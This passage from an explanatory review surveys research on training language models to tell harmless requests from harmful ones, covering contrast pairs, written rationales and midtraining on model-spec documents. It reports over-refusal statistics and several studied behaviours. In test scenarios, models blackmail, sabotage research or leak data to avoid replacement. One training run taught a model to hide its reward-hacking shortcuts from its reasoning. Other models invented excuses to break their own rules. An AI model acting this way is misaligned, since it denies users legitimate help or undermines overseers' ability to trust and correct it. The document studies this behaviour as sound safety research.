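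Mouli and colleagues prove that editing a text based on its most likely context can't enforce more invariance than considering every possible context, and can enforce less. They propose giving editors several plausible contexts for each text instead.

The same problem could easily arise with requests. An editor who assumes that anyone asking how to blow up a bus is planning an attack will replace the bus with a balloon. A film crew planning a stunt might ask the same question, but the editor won't write that version, which would separate the purpose from the object. This is an inference from the theorem, and establishing how often it happens would take an experiment with real editors.

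Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, describe when label-preserving edits do work. They trained classifiers to identify medical conditions from hospital notes. Hospitals tend to send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the condition at one hospital but mislead the classifier at another. Ideally, the training data would include every patient's note as each caregiver would have written it, with the condition unchanged.

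Rewriting a note in another caregiver's style can change its medical content. For example, if a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a naive rewrite in that caregiver's style might add invented blood pressure readings. Feder and colleagues therefore used extra data, such as medications and laboratory results, to match similar patients. They then estimated how caregiver C would have written a patient's final note. They took a numerical representation of the patient's earlier note and added the change between the earlier and final notes of a similar patient whose final note C wrote. This assumes that the change would have been the same for both patients.

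On notes from a hospital outside the training data, this raised precision (the share of identified conditions that were correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of actual conditions identified) by more than 8. Asking a language model for extra examples without matching helped much less.

Another experiment introduced a correlation between a restaurant review's rating and whether it mentioned food. When the correlation changed, accuracy was 64% without augmentation, 62% with unmatched rewrites and 75% with matched ones. Without the introduced correlation, augmentation made almost no difference (85% without it and 84% with it), so the gain from matched rewrites seems to come from removing the shortcut.

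However, the researchers had to know in advance that caregiver style and mentions of food were the shortcuts. The workers who edited film reviews didn't need to know the shortcuts, but they had to recognise everything that bears on sentiment. For a request's intent, a developer rarely has a complete list of either the shortcuts or the relevant evidence.

### Edits written by models

Language models can now write edits far more cheaply than people can, so it is practical to produce many more. But models' edits also repeat certain patterns. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) compared edits that GPT-3 wrote unaided with edits it wrote when given words from related texts retrieved by a search system. GPT-3 used negation in 1,400 of its language-inference edits when unaided and in 691 when it had the extra words.

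The difference affected what models learned. HANS tests whether models wrongly assume that sentences sharing many words agree in meaning. A model scored 68.2% on it when trained without edits, 64.4% with GPT-3's unaided edits, and 72.6% with the more varied edits. For film reviews, both kinds of edit improved results on text from other sources, and the varied edits did better than human edits on all three sources tested. In a hand-checked sample, about 40% of the labels on the varied edits were wrong, so the variety apparently made up for many labeling errors.

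Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) similarly found in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that larger, more natural changes to a text worked better than minimal human edits for sentiment in some settings. Keeping edits minimal makes it clear which change matters, but the model sees fewer kinds of change.

Edits written by newer models have had mixed results, as human edits have. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested model-written edits in several languages, using human-written counterfactuals as out-of-distribution data. The edits generally made topic classifiers more robust but made language-inference models less robust in English. For inference in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, edits in several languages helped. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that researchers have paid limited attention to using such edits to fine-tune large language models.

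Reward models offer a more promising use, because developers already know some of their shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies five such biases, including a preference for jargon and for vague answers. The researchers rewrote rejected replies to add the unwanted feature, paired them with the preferred replies, and fine-tuned reward models on these pairs. This substantially reduced all five biases, but each pair addresses a bias that somebody had already identified.

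*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't require the developer to name every shortcut. A language model first identifies the qualities that should make an answer good, then writes pairs of answers that differ in one of those qualities. It also writes pairs that differ mainly in features that shouldn't matter, and these are labeled as ties. The method relies on the language model identifying the qualities of a good answer correctly.

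### Harmless requests matched to harmful ones

Contrasting examples are a natural way to reduce over-refusal. Developers already include harmless requests in safety training so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything, but these are usually general requests that don't much resemble the harmful ones. Training on "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" doesn't teach the model to stop associating "blow up" with refusal.

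In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how much the resemblance matters. They call what remains of a harmful training request after the harmful part is removed a refusal trigger. Their example is a request for help making a video in which actors pose as real customers. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but if they appear in training only before refusals, the model may learn to associate them with refusing.

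GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then had to answer the new version, as a check that it was harmless. Each harmful request and its rewrite form a contrast pair.

The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused requests. They trained it on the harmful requests plus either about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset or just 248 matched rewrites. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused in five sets from other sources.

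| Harmless test set | Before safety training | With general requests | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general dialogue) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| SQL-1K (database code) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 17% | 100% | 59% |

The matched requests did far better than the general requests with about one-ninetieth as many examples, apparently because they resemble the harmful requests. When GPT-4o made them less similar by dropping one detail, the refusal rate on Koala rose from 21% to 55%. Dropping more details raised it to 60%, about the same as with the general requests.

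The benefit transferred to new requests, but unevenly. Refusals nearly disappeared on mathematics and database code, where few people would see any danger, but stayed above 50% on the two sets designed to look harmful, which are the closest to the balloon question. Safety also decreased slightly. The share of harmful SorryBench requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 1% to 8%, compared with 86% before safety training. All these rates come from searching replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so an evasive reply without such a phrase counts as an answer.

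The gap on the harder sets may mean that 248 pairs covered too few kinds of resemblance, which would fit Joshi and He's account of incomplete edits. It may also mean that the model needs a finer distinction than it can learn from examples with the harmful part deleted. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Contrast inside the model

Adding harmless requests to the training data changes which answers the model practises. Another option is to change how the model represents the requests before it learns to refuse anything. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, start from the observation that training a model to refuse one prompt also changes its probability of refusing others. For prompts x and x′,

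ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K compares the two prompts' gradients, meaning the directions in which adjusting the model's weights would change its output for each. If the gradients are similar, an update that makes the model refuse x also makes it refuse x′.

A linear model that represents each request by two numbers illustrates this. The first number is for the phrase "blow up" and the second is for a dangerous target, so the house question is (1, 1) and the balloon question is (1, 0). The model's gradient for a request is this pair of numbers, so K for two requests is the dot product of their pairs. K is 2 for the house question with itself and 1 for the balloon question with the house question, so each update that increases refusal of the house question has half as much effect on the balloon question. If the model represented the phrase with 0.1 instead of 1, these values would be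 1.01 and 0.01, and the effect on the balloon question would be about 1% of the effect on the house question.

Lu and colleagues estimated K for harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, and found that it was high from the start and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. Their method, discernment via contrastive refinement, therefore adds a stage before that training. This stage uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset. It trains the network so that, at a layer roughly in the middle, the internal states of prompts from the same group move closer together and those from different groups move apart, most strongly for the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay fixed. Ordinary safety training then uses 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe responses.

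The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The four middle columns show how often the model complied with harmless requests from sources it hadn't trained on, and the last column shows how often its responses to harmful prompts were safe.

| Training | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 87% | 34% | 87% | 80% | 95% |
| XSTest prompts added to that training | 89% | 53% | 85% | 83% | 95% |
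| Contrastive refinement first | 96% | 71% | 94% | 91% | 94% |

The last two rows use the same 250 harmless prompts, so the training method matters as well as the choice of prompts. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern on OR-Bench, where adding the prompts to ordinary training left compliance at 59% and contrastive refinement raised it to 85%. The extra stage had some drawbacks. Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model preferred the refined model's answers to the ordinary model's in 46% of comparisons.

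The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and are not edited pairs. Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes separated prompts from different datasets almost perfectly by picking up phrasing. Contrastive refinement could likewise teach a model to separate the short, carefully written XSTest questions from the other dataset's prompts by phrasing rather than intent.

Lu and colleagues report one result that counts against the model relying on style alone. XSTest also contains harmful questions in the same style as its harmless ones, but the contrastive stage didn't use them. During the safety training that followed, Qwen2.5-1.5B became more likely to refuse those harmful questions but not the harmless ones. A rule based only on style would have treated both groups alike. The harmless questions had appeared in training, however, so the model may partly have memorised them. Pairs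 in which neither question appeared in training would be a stronger test.

### How much of the purpose a pair contains

Each request in a contrast pair still has only an outcome label, and the model trains on it like any other example. The additional information comes from the editor's choice of what to change. A person who replaces "house" with "balloon" uses their understanding of why people ask such questions to find a small change that reverses the correct response. The pair eliminates every rule that depends only on what the two requests share, which neither a single labelled request nor two unrelated ones can do.

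But the pair doesn't include the reason for the change. The house and the balloon fit a rule about what the person wants to achieve and a list of objects that one mustn't blow up equally well. Distinguishing between the two requires a pair in which the object stays the same and the purpose changes, such as a demolition engineer and an arsonist asking about the same house. OpenSafeIntent's prompts have this form, but they were written for testing. Neither refusal experiment systematically trained on pairs that change only the purpose.

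A model trained on such pairs may react only to the words that reveal the purpose, which is also a weakness of tests that take the same form. In the filing cabinet example, GPT-4o signalled the harmless purpose with "legally and securely". If most harmless rewrites contained a phrase like that, a model could learn that adding "legally" makes any request acceptable, much as Joshi and He's models learned that "not" means contradiction. A developer can prevent this by including harmful requests that contain the word and harmless ones that don't, but only after noticing that the word has become a cue.

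## Do written reasons teach what the label leaves out?

An editor who writes a contrast pair could also write down a reason that the labels leave out, such as "Refuse, because blowing up a house could kill the people inside." This reason is evidence against a rule based on the phrase "blow up" and against a bare list of objects that one mustn't blow up. Training on such reasons is called rationale supervision. How much a model gains from a reason depends on how the training uses it.

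### Three ways to train on a reason

In the first form, annotators highlight the words or sentences that justify the label. The model then has to predict the highlights as well as the label, which adds a term to the loss:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ × (error in predicting the highlights),

where x is the text, y is the label and λ sets how much the highlights count. Some models go further and predict the label from only the words they have selected, so the rest of the text can't affect the answer. For the house question, an annotator would presumably highlight "blow up" and "house". This discourages the model from relying on "How do I", but it doesn't tell the model whether the two words matter because of what the person wants to achieve or because "house" is on a list.

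The second form puts an explanation in the response that the model learns to write. The third puts reasoning before the response, as OpenAI's deliberative alignment does. Neither needs a new loss, because the reason simply becomes part of the target text. For a reason r and an answer y, the usual loss splits into two terms, which depend on the order:

answer first: −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

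reason first: −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

When the answer comes before the reason, training on the reason can affect the answer only by changing weights that the model uses for both. When the reason comes first, the model can use it to choose the answer, but the loss rewards only writing the reason and giving the answer, not basing the answer on the reason. If the phrase "blow up" predicts refusal perfectly in the training data, a model can make the last term very small by refusing because of the phrase, while still writing a sensible paragraph about danger to life.

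### A mixed early record

In early experiments, highlights improved accuracy more than robustness. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), Chen, He and colleagues trained BERT-based models to check claims against a passage or answer questions about it. They then tested the models on passages with an added sentence that resembled the claim or question but didn't change the correct answer. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried."

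One of their models selects sentences from the passage, then answers using only those sentences. It can learn which sentences to select from the answer labels alone or from the labels and highlights together. The table gives its scores in percent on three datasets, before and after the researchers added the misleading sentence.

| Dataset | Labels only, original | Labels only, sentence added | With highlights, original | With highlights, sentence added |
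|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 87.8 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| MultiRC (questions) | 65.4 | 63.6 | 68.7 | 63.7 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 77.1 | 56.5 | 86.5 | 56.5 |

Highlights raised the scores on original passages by 2 to 9 points, but the scores with the added sentence hardly changed.

The model's selections on FEVER suggest why. When the misleading sentence came first in the passage, the model trained on highlights selected the real evidence 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the model trained only on labels. But it also selected the misleading sentence 88% of the time, compared with 56%. The highlights marked the evidence in each passage without explaining why it was evidence, and the model had probably learned to select sentences that resemble the claim, as both of these do.

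Chen and colleagues inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training passages and penalised the highlight-trained model for selecting them. Its accuracy on altered FEVER passages rose from 81% to 86%, even though the inserted sentences had nothing to do with the claims. The method is similar to using contrast pairs, but it applies to the reason instead of the label.

Written explanations can carry more information than highlights, but they have also had mixed results. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as identifying a writer's stance or a text's topic. They showed a commercial language model the correct training answers, had it write about 250,000 reasons for them, and compared several ways of training on the reasons. The table gives average scores over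 five tasks for the smallest model, Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 73.4 |
| Reason, then answer | 61.3 |
| Answer, then reason | 68.1 |
| Answer and reason as separate examples, one shared average loss | 70.5 |
| Answer and reason as separate examples, each with its own average loss | 77.0 |

Only the last method did better than training on the answer alone. A model with 7 billion parameters also did worse with the reason first, averaging 80.0 compared with 88.5 when trained on the answer alone.

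The last two rows suggest that the length of the reasons is part of the problem. Suppose an answer has 2 tokens and its reason has 98. If training averages the loss over all 100 tokens, the answer gets 2% of the weight, and the model mostly learns to write reasons. If training averages the two losses separately and adds them, the answer gets half the weight. So some failures of rationale supervision may come from giving the answer too little weight rather than from flaws in the reasons.

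The results were more encouraging for tasks that the model had not trained on. Shi and colleagues trained on every kind of task except one, then tested on the one left out. Adding reasons to the training data significantly improved performance, to a level comparable with models ten times as large. This is closer to the kind of transfer that learning intent requires. However, the reasons came from a stronger language model, so the smaller models may have gained from its general knowledge of language rather than from learning why each answer was right.

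Reasons from people don't guarantee a benefit either. In *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) extracted technical problems from scientific papers, along with the solutions and the scientists' stated reasons for choosing them. Qwen3-32B proposed better solutions when trained on both the solutions and the reasons than when trained on the solutions alone. Adding the reasons made no significant difference for a second model of the same size, and neither model did better than it had before the training.

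### Taking out the refusal sentence

Safety training is a more direct test, because many refusals already include a reason. In the dataset that Kim and Kim used, 89% of the responses open with a stock refusal and then explain it. Models trained on such responses still refuse the balloon question, so either they learn very little from the reasons or something else in the responses cancels the reasons' effect.

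To find out which, Kim and Kim kept the same 256 harmful requests and varied only the responses. Another language model edited the responses to move the refusal sentence, remove it, or change how specific the reason was. The training data also included the same 1,024 ordinary instructions each time. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest and OKTest) and with harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

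| Response to harmful training requests | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal sentence | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

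Adding a reason after a stock refusal didn't raise compliance on XSTest, which was 39% with the reason and 48% without it. Removing the stock refusal and keeping the reason raised compliance to 71%.

A stock refusal is in effect an outcome label in words, so a model can learn when to produce it from anything harmful requests have in common, including their vocabulary. The refusal also comes first, so the model has chosen whether to refuse before it reaches the reason. Moving the refusal to the end raised compliance to 60%.

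A fixed opening can lower compliance even when it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, compliance fell from 71% to 44%, presumably because the phrase had become a signal that a refusal should follow. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different phrasings gave 55% compliance, which is higher than with one fixed sentence but lower than with no opening sentence.

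Much of the improvement therefore came from removing a harmful signal, and not necessarily from what the reasons taught. The last two rows of the table are better evidence that the content of a reason matters. In both variants, the response contains a reason and no stock refusal. For a request about counterfeit money, the general version begins "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal", while the specific version begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal". Compliance on XSTest was 66% with general reasons and 80% with specific ones. A model has to work out what the user is asking for in order to write the specific version, whereas the general version would fit almost any harmful request.

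Reasons are longer than stock refusals, but their length seems unlikely to explain their advantage, because single-sentence reasons about as long as a refusal kept most of it in all four models tested. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test requests didn't close the gap between models trained with the refusal sentence and those trained without it, so prompting a model to reason doesn't seem to make up for the training. The advantage of reasons alone also held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

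Safety fell only slightly. For Llama, removing the refusal sentence left compliance with AdvBench at 2% and raised compliance with MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 6%. With GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of the original model, compliance was 0% and 2%, so the increase may come from the judge. Mistral-7B's compliance, however, rose from 1% and 0% with the stock refusal to 6% and 8% with reasons that named the request. On four collections that include requests designed to get around safety training, removing the refusal sentence made almost no difference to either model on average.

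Kim and Kim also tested which words affected the response by removing each word of a request in turn and measuring how much the model's uncertainty about how to begin its response changed. They then classified the most influential words by hand for 79 XSTest requests. For the model trained with stock refusals, the most influential words were isolated risky words in 48 requests and conveyed the meaning of the request in only 7. For the model trained on reasons alone, they conveyed the meaning in 78. The classification is somewhat subjective, but it suggests that the second model relied on more than single alarming words.

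This is fairly good transfer, since the test requests came from other sources and the training data didn't include harmless requests designed to resemble the harmful ones. But the reasons mostly concern the act, not the person's purpose. A reason like "Counterfeiting money is illegal" can teach a model which acts are harmful. It doesn't help the model tell a demolition engineer from an arsonist when both ask about blowing up the same house, because an objection to blowing up houses applies to both.

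### Reasons for the model's own conduct

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing Claude models reasons changes how they behave when they act for themselves. It used three fictional scenarios in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples.

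| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, correct behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, correct behaviour with ethical reasoning shown | about 3% |
| The same with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

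In the examples behind the second and third rows, the model never takes the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 examples of the correct behaviour alone made surprisingly little difference. A model can fit those examples by learning a narrow rule about that kind of story, while the reasoning connects the behaviour to considerations that apply elsewhere.

The advice data is stronger evidence of transfer. In those conversations, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model discusses what the user should do. The model has no goal of its own and takes no action, so the examples look very different from the test scenarios. Yet training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 28 times as many tokens of data resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned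 behaviour.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

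It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reasons themselves. Kutasov and colleagues got examples with more ethical reasoning by giving extra instructions to the model that wrote them, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to admit uncertainty, act openly, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The resulting examples therefore differed in the attitudes they expressed as well as in how much they explained.

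The same problem affects the advice data. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Without this step, unethical actions fell only to 19%. The unrewritten responses also advised on ethical dilemmas and presumably gave reasons, so giving reasons was apparently not enough. Rewriting could have improved the advice's judgement, tone or thoroughness. An experiment that kept every recommendation fixed and changed only the reasons would separate these effects, as Kim and Kim's edits did for refusals.

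The experiments also concern the model's own conduct and not a user's intent. The model could do well without working out why anyone had asked for anything. They support rationale supervision for intent only by analogy: examples that explain a decision can transfer further than examples that merely show it. (Anthropic also trained models on documents about the principles themselves, which is a different method.)

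### Reasons that don't govern the decision

The loss for reason-first training allows a model to learn to recite good reasons while deciding on other grounds. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that a model's written reasoning can be an unreliable account of how it reached its answer. Rationale supervision might therefore improve the reasons a model writes without changing how it decides.

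An accident at Google shows that training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking) to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions with the characteristics of a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

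If the 26% increase means 126 shortcuts for every 100 at the start, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to about 80. The model could reduce the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and it seems to have learned not to mention them. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

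The run was small and contributed to no released model. It used a penalty in reinforcement learning, whereas Kutasov and colleagues, like Kim and Kim, trained models to imitate good explanations. Imitation gives a model less incentive to hide anything. But a grader that rewards written reasons when they mention the user's purpose would create a similar problem, since a model could earn the reward by mentioning the purpose and still refuse because of a phrase in the request.

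Even without such a penalty, reasoning might not guide a decision. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) argues that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a response the model was going to give anyway. Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and scored the harmfulness of both the reasoning and the final answer. The reasoning mostly stayed safe throughout, with little exploration of harmful possibilities. When it did become harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

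This is weak evidence that the reasoning only justifies an answer that was already settled. We would also expect the reasoning to match the answer if the reasoning determined it. All the prompts were also harmful, so there was little need to consider several interpretations before refusing. Distinguishing the two explanations requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

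Kim and Kumar's proposed remedy provides some evidence that training the reasoning matters. Reinforcement learning usually gives the reasoning and the answer the same reward, based on the answer. On harmful prompts, they instead rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities, up to a limit, and separately rewarded the answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. They wanted the model to be able to consider a dangerous reading of a request without letting that reading determine its response.

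The researchers combined safety under attack and compliance with harmless requests into one score, where 1 would be perfect on both. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for the same model trained with a reward for the answer alone. The improvement is modest, but it puts the model ahead of a comparable one with 7 billion parameters, which scored 0.909.

Kim and Kumar also replaced the beginning of each model's reasoning with harmful text written by another model. On one set of harmful prompts, their model's answers scored 0.90 for safety, and Qwen3-1.7B's scored 0.61. This is useful protection against attacks on the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning guides the answer, because an answer that stays safe whatever the reasoning contains may depend on it less.

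Training could address this with examples in which a different reason calls for a different answer. In Gao and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a stated rule mattered only once the loss also penalised giving the same answer after a misleading rule. Kim and Kim's training data has no such contrast, because each harmful request has one reason, which always supports withholding help. Examples that paired the demolition engineer with the arsonist, and gave the reason for each response, would require the model to connect the purpose to the decision.

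## Can teaching the purpose first change what the same labels teach?

A written reason in a training response explains only one example. Developers could instead teach a model the reasons before it trains on the labelled examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in three stages.

The first stage is ordinary pretraining. The second is called midtraining because it falls between the other two. In this stage, the model learns to predict invented documents, such as memos, research reports and blog posts, just as it would any other text. A language model writes these documents as plain text rather than conversations, and they discuss the model spec (a description of how the developers want the model to behave) and the reasons behind it. In the third stage, the developers fine-tune the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour they want.

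### Same cheeses, different values

Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant says which cheeses it prefers, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model could learn from these conversations to prefer affordable things, to prefer American things, or just to prefer certain cheeses, because all three rules fit the data.

The researchers wrote two model specs with the same cheese preferences. One explained them by the value of affordability, and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. They tested both on subjects unrelated to cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic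 and cultural questions.

The two copies received identical labels and ended up with different rules, so the labels can't have determined the rule. The documents did, and probability theory suggests how. For two rules A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The first ratio on the right compares how well the rules predict the data. For the cheese conversations it is 1, because both rules predict them equally well. If the documents made affordability ten times as plausible as American identity before fine-tuning, it is still ten times as plausible afterwards. Neural networks don't carry out this calculation exactly, but it is a useful guide to what documents can and can't do.

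The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as a direct consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

Documents can also influence which of several properties a model learns from the same examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested this with harmful advice written in distinctive styles, such as German or Shakespearean English. Midtraining on documents let the style spread to other conversations while suppressing the spread of the harmful behaviour, though a method that changes the training prompts worked better.

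### Do the documents change what the labels teach?

Li and colleagues tested whether the documents about American values were enough by themselves to explain why the model became more pro-American. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalised less well than copies trained on both.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured the combined effect more strictly. Let T be how often a model expresses the value. They calculated

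T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model expresses the value 20% of the time with neither kind of training, 25% with only the cheese conversations and 50% with only the documents. If the two effects add up, the model with both will express it 55% of the time, and the result is zero. If the model expresses it 75% of the time, the result is 20 points, which means the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations. The table gives the actual results in percentage points.

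| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly positive, Gemma's America effect is marginal, and the other five can't be distinguished from zero. Only Granite shows a clear effect for both values. The replication used one training run per condition, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the original materials. Still, it suggests that documents can change what a model learns from labels, but not reliably, at least in small models.

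### A test with higher stakes

Li and colleagues also tested whether midtraining makes models behave better when they act as agents. In these tests, the model handled a company's email, discovered that the company might replace it, and had a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The model spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools and no such opportunities to do harm.

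They compared their method with a baseline modelled on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for making models "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples". Those methods used written safety policies to produce labels but never showed the policies to the model.

Deliberative alignment begins with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. The developers put the relevant policy in the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning about the policy, then its answer. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it has to learn to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

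The table shows how often two Qwen models took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning (the baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining followed by examples without reasoning also did better than the baseline on both models. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got similar figures, including 3% and 11% for the full method.

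The baseline copies only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, so these results don't show how OpenAI's full method would compare. The documents also discussed self-preservation, the motive the test provokes, though in terms of general principles.

The advantage depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied it from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Midtraining on these documents reduced the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But with the most data, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents, as long as the examples included reasoning. Either enough reasoning data makes the documents unnecessary, or the test had become too easy to reveal a difference.

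### Rules with and without reasons

Li and colleagues wrote three model specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third added subrules until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for each.

Adding subrules or reasons to the rules reduced harmful actions. Reasons were better than subrules at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify causing harm. The Decoder gives the example of a model treating its own deletion as an irreversible action that its rules tell it to prevent. Qwen2.5 misused policy in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

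A later experiment found little benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, each on documents, examples and rewards based on one of three constitutions. All three contained the same five rules, including avoiding harm and being honest. One gave no reason for the rules, one told the model to follow them because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a rule to be pro-American. The resulting models differed little on tests of misalignment, honesty and capability.

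This result is weaker evidence against teaching reasons than it seems, because the reasons were strange. In the third constitution, the reason for avoiding harm was that America needs the world to trust its AI. Learning that reason, even perfectly, might do little to help a model decide whether a request is harmful. Li and colleagues' reasons instead explained what could go wrong with the behaviour itself.

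Khursheed and colleagues also tested what happens when later training rewards breaking the rules. They rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the models trained on a constitution. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same.

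Training on a constitution still affected how the models reasoned. When these models gave harmful answers, they first argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. So a model that knows its rules well can use that knowledge to find excuses for breaking them.

### Anthropic's documents and stories

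Anthropic has used similar documents to train its Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on general conversations. This reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users.

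One explanation is that Claude's earlier safety training left gaps, and that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, partly from science fiction. In one test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs changes how the model predicts AIs in general will act, and the narration can include a character's reasons as well as its actions.

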